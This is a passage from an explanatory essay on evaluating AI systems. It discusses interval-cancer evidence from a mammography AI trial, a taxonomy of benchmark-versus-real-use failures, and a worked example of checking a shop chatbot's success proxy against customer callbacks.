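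The rise in sensitivity needs the same care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers, so each extra cancer found raises it, even if that cancer is harmless. If the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even with no reduction in interval cancers.

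Interval cancers are also a surrogate for deaths, which would take many more years to count. The trial tested only one product, in one country, with experienced radiologists. Still, the interval cancer results give health services that must decide now much better evidence than the early detection figures did.

### Measuring what people can do

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collect cases from education, health care, software and law in which AI systems did well on tests but disappointed in use. They sort the causes into three kinds: a convenient measure replaces the real goal, an average hides failures among particular groups, or a short-term result is mistaken for a lasting one. Because they chose cases that illustrate the problem, the collection can't show how common it is.

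The last of these causes has received little attention in this field. A programmer may finish more tasks with an assistant and gradually lose the ability to work without it. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore define utility as the change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Capability is a list of measurements, such as the quality of decisions and how much a student remembers, and evaluators are advised not to combine these into one number too early. They would first list the people affected and their goals, then choose measurements for each goal, work out how the system might change people's behaviour, and follow the results over time.

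The result depends heavily on what counts as "before." Suppose a trainee scores 60 on a test without AI and 80 with an assistant, a gain of 20 points. Six months later she scores 62 without it, while similar trainees who never had the assistant score 70. She has gained 2 points of lasting skill relative to her own earlier score, but she is 8 points behind the other trainees. Mondal and Bhardwaj's formula allows several baselines. Of the ones used here, only the comparison with other trainees accounts for ordinary learning, but it is also the most expensive because it needs a control group.

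Simulated users are one of the tools suggested for cutting costs. They may help find obvious faults, but the simulated patients in the British medical experiment were a poor guide to real ones, so evaluators need to check simulations against real users before relying on their scores.

### Testing a proxy in practice

A firm can find out whether its proxy works without a trial of 100,000 people. A shop's chatbot, for example, might count a case as solved if the customer leaves without asking for a person. The shop should first write down its goal in terms it can check, for instance that two weeks later the customer's problem is gone and they have not had to contact the shop again.

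Next, the staff list the ways the two could differ. For example, a customer who gives up in frustration is counted as a false pass, and one who gets the right answer but asks for a person to confirm it is counted as a false fail. The people who deal with complaints can help with the list, because they have seen cases that the chatbot's developers have not. The list also shows the staff what to look for in the records.

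Then the shop measures both on the same cases. Suppose the chatbot counts 80% of its cases as solved. The shop picks 100 of those and 100 of the others at random, and calls the customers. It finds that 70 of the first group and 20 of the second really had their problem solved:

true success rate = 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 60%

The proxy is 20 points too high, with false passes in 24% of cases and false fails in 4%. The margin of error on the 60% is about 7 points either way. The shop needs to sample both solved and unsolved cases, because calling only customers whose cases the chatbot counted as solved would never reveal a false fail. It should also look at important groups separately, such as customers who write in a second language, and call more of them if there are too few to judge. Customers who don't answer the phone could also skew the estimate, because they may be the ones who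 gave up.

The 60% applies only to this version of the chatbot. Suppose the developers spend three months raising the share of cases counted as solved, and it reaches 90%. If the old relation held, the true rate would now be 65%. The shop repeats the calls and finds that 60 of 100 cases counted as solved were really solved, and again 20 of 100 of the others:

true success rate = 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 56%

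The fall from 60% to 56% could easily be chance, but a real 10-point rise to match the proxy's is unlikely. The drop from 70 to 60 among the cases counted as solved matters more. It suggests that Prentice's condition has failed, because a case counted as solved may be less likely to be a real success with the new version than with the old. With 100 calls in each round, that drop could also be chance, so the shop should make several hundred more before it rewards anyone for the 90%. It should also keep the list of customers to call away from the team that tunes the chatbot, or the team may start tuning it to do well on the calls.
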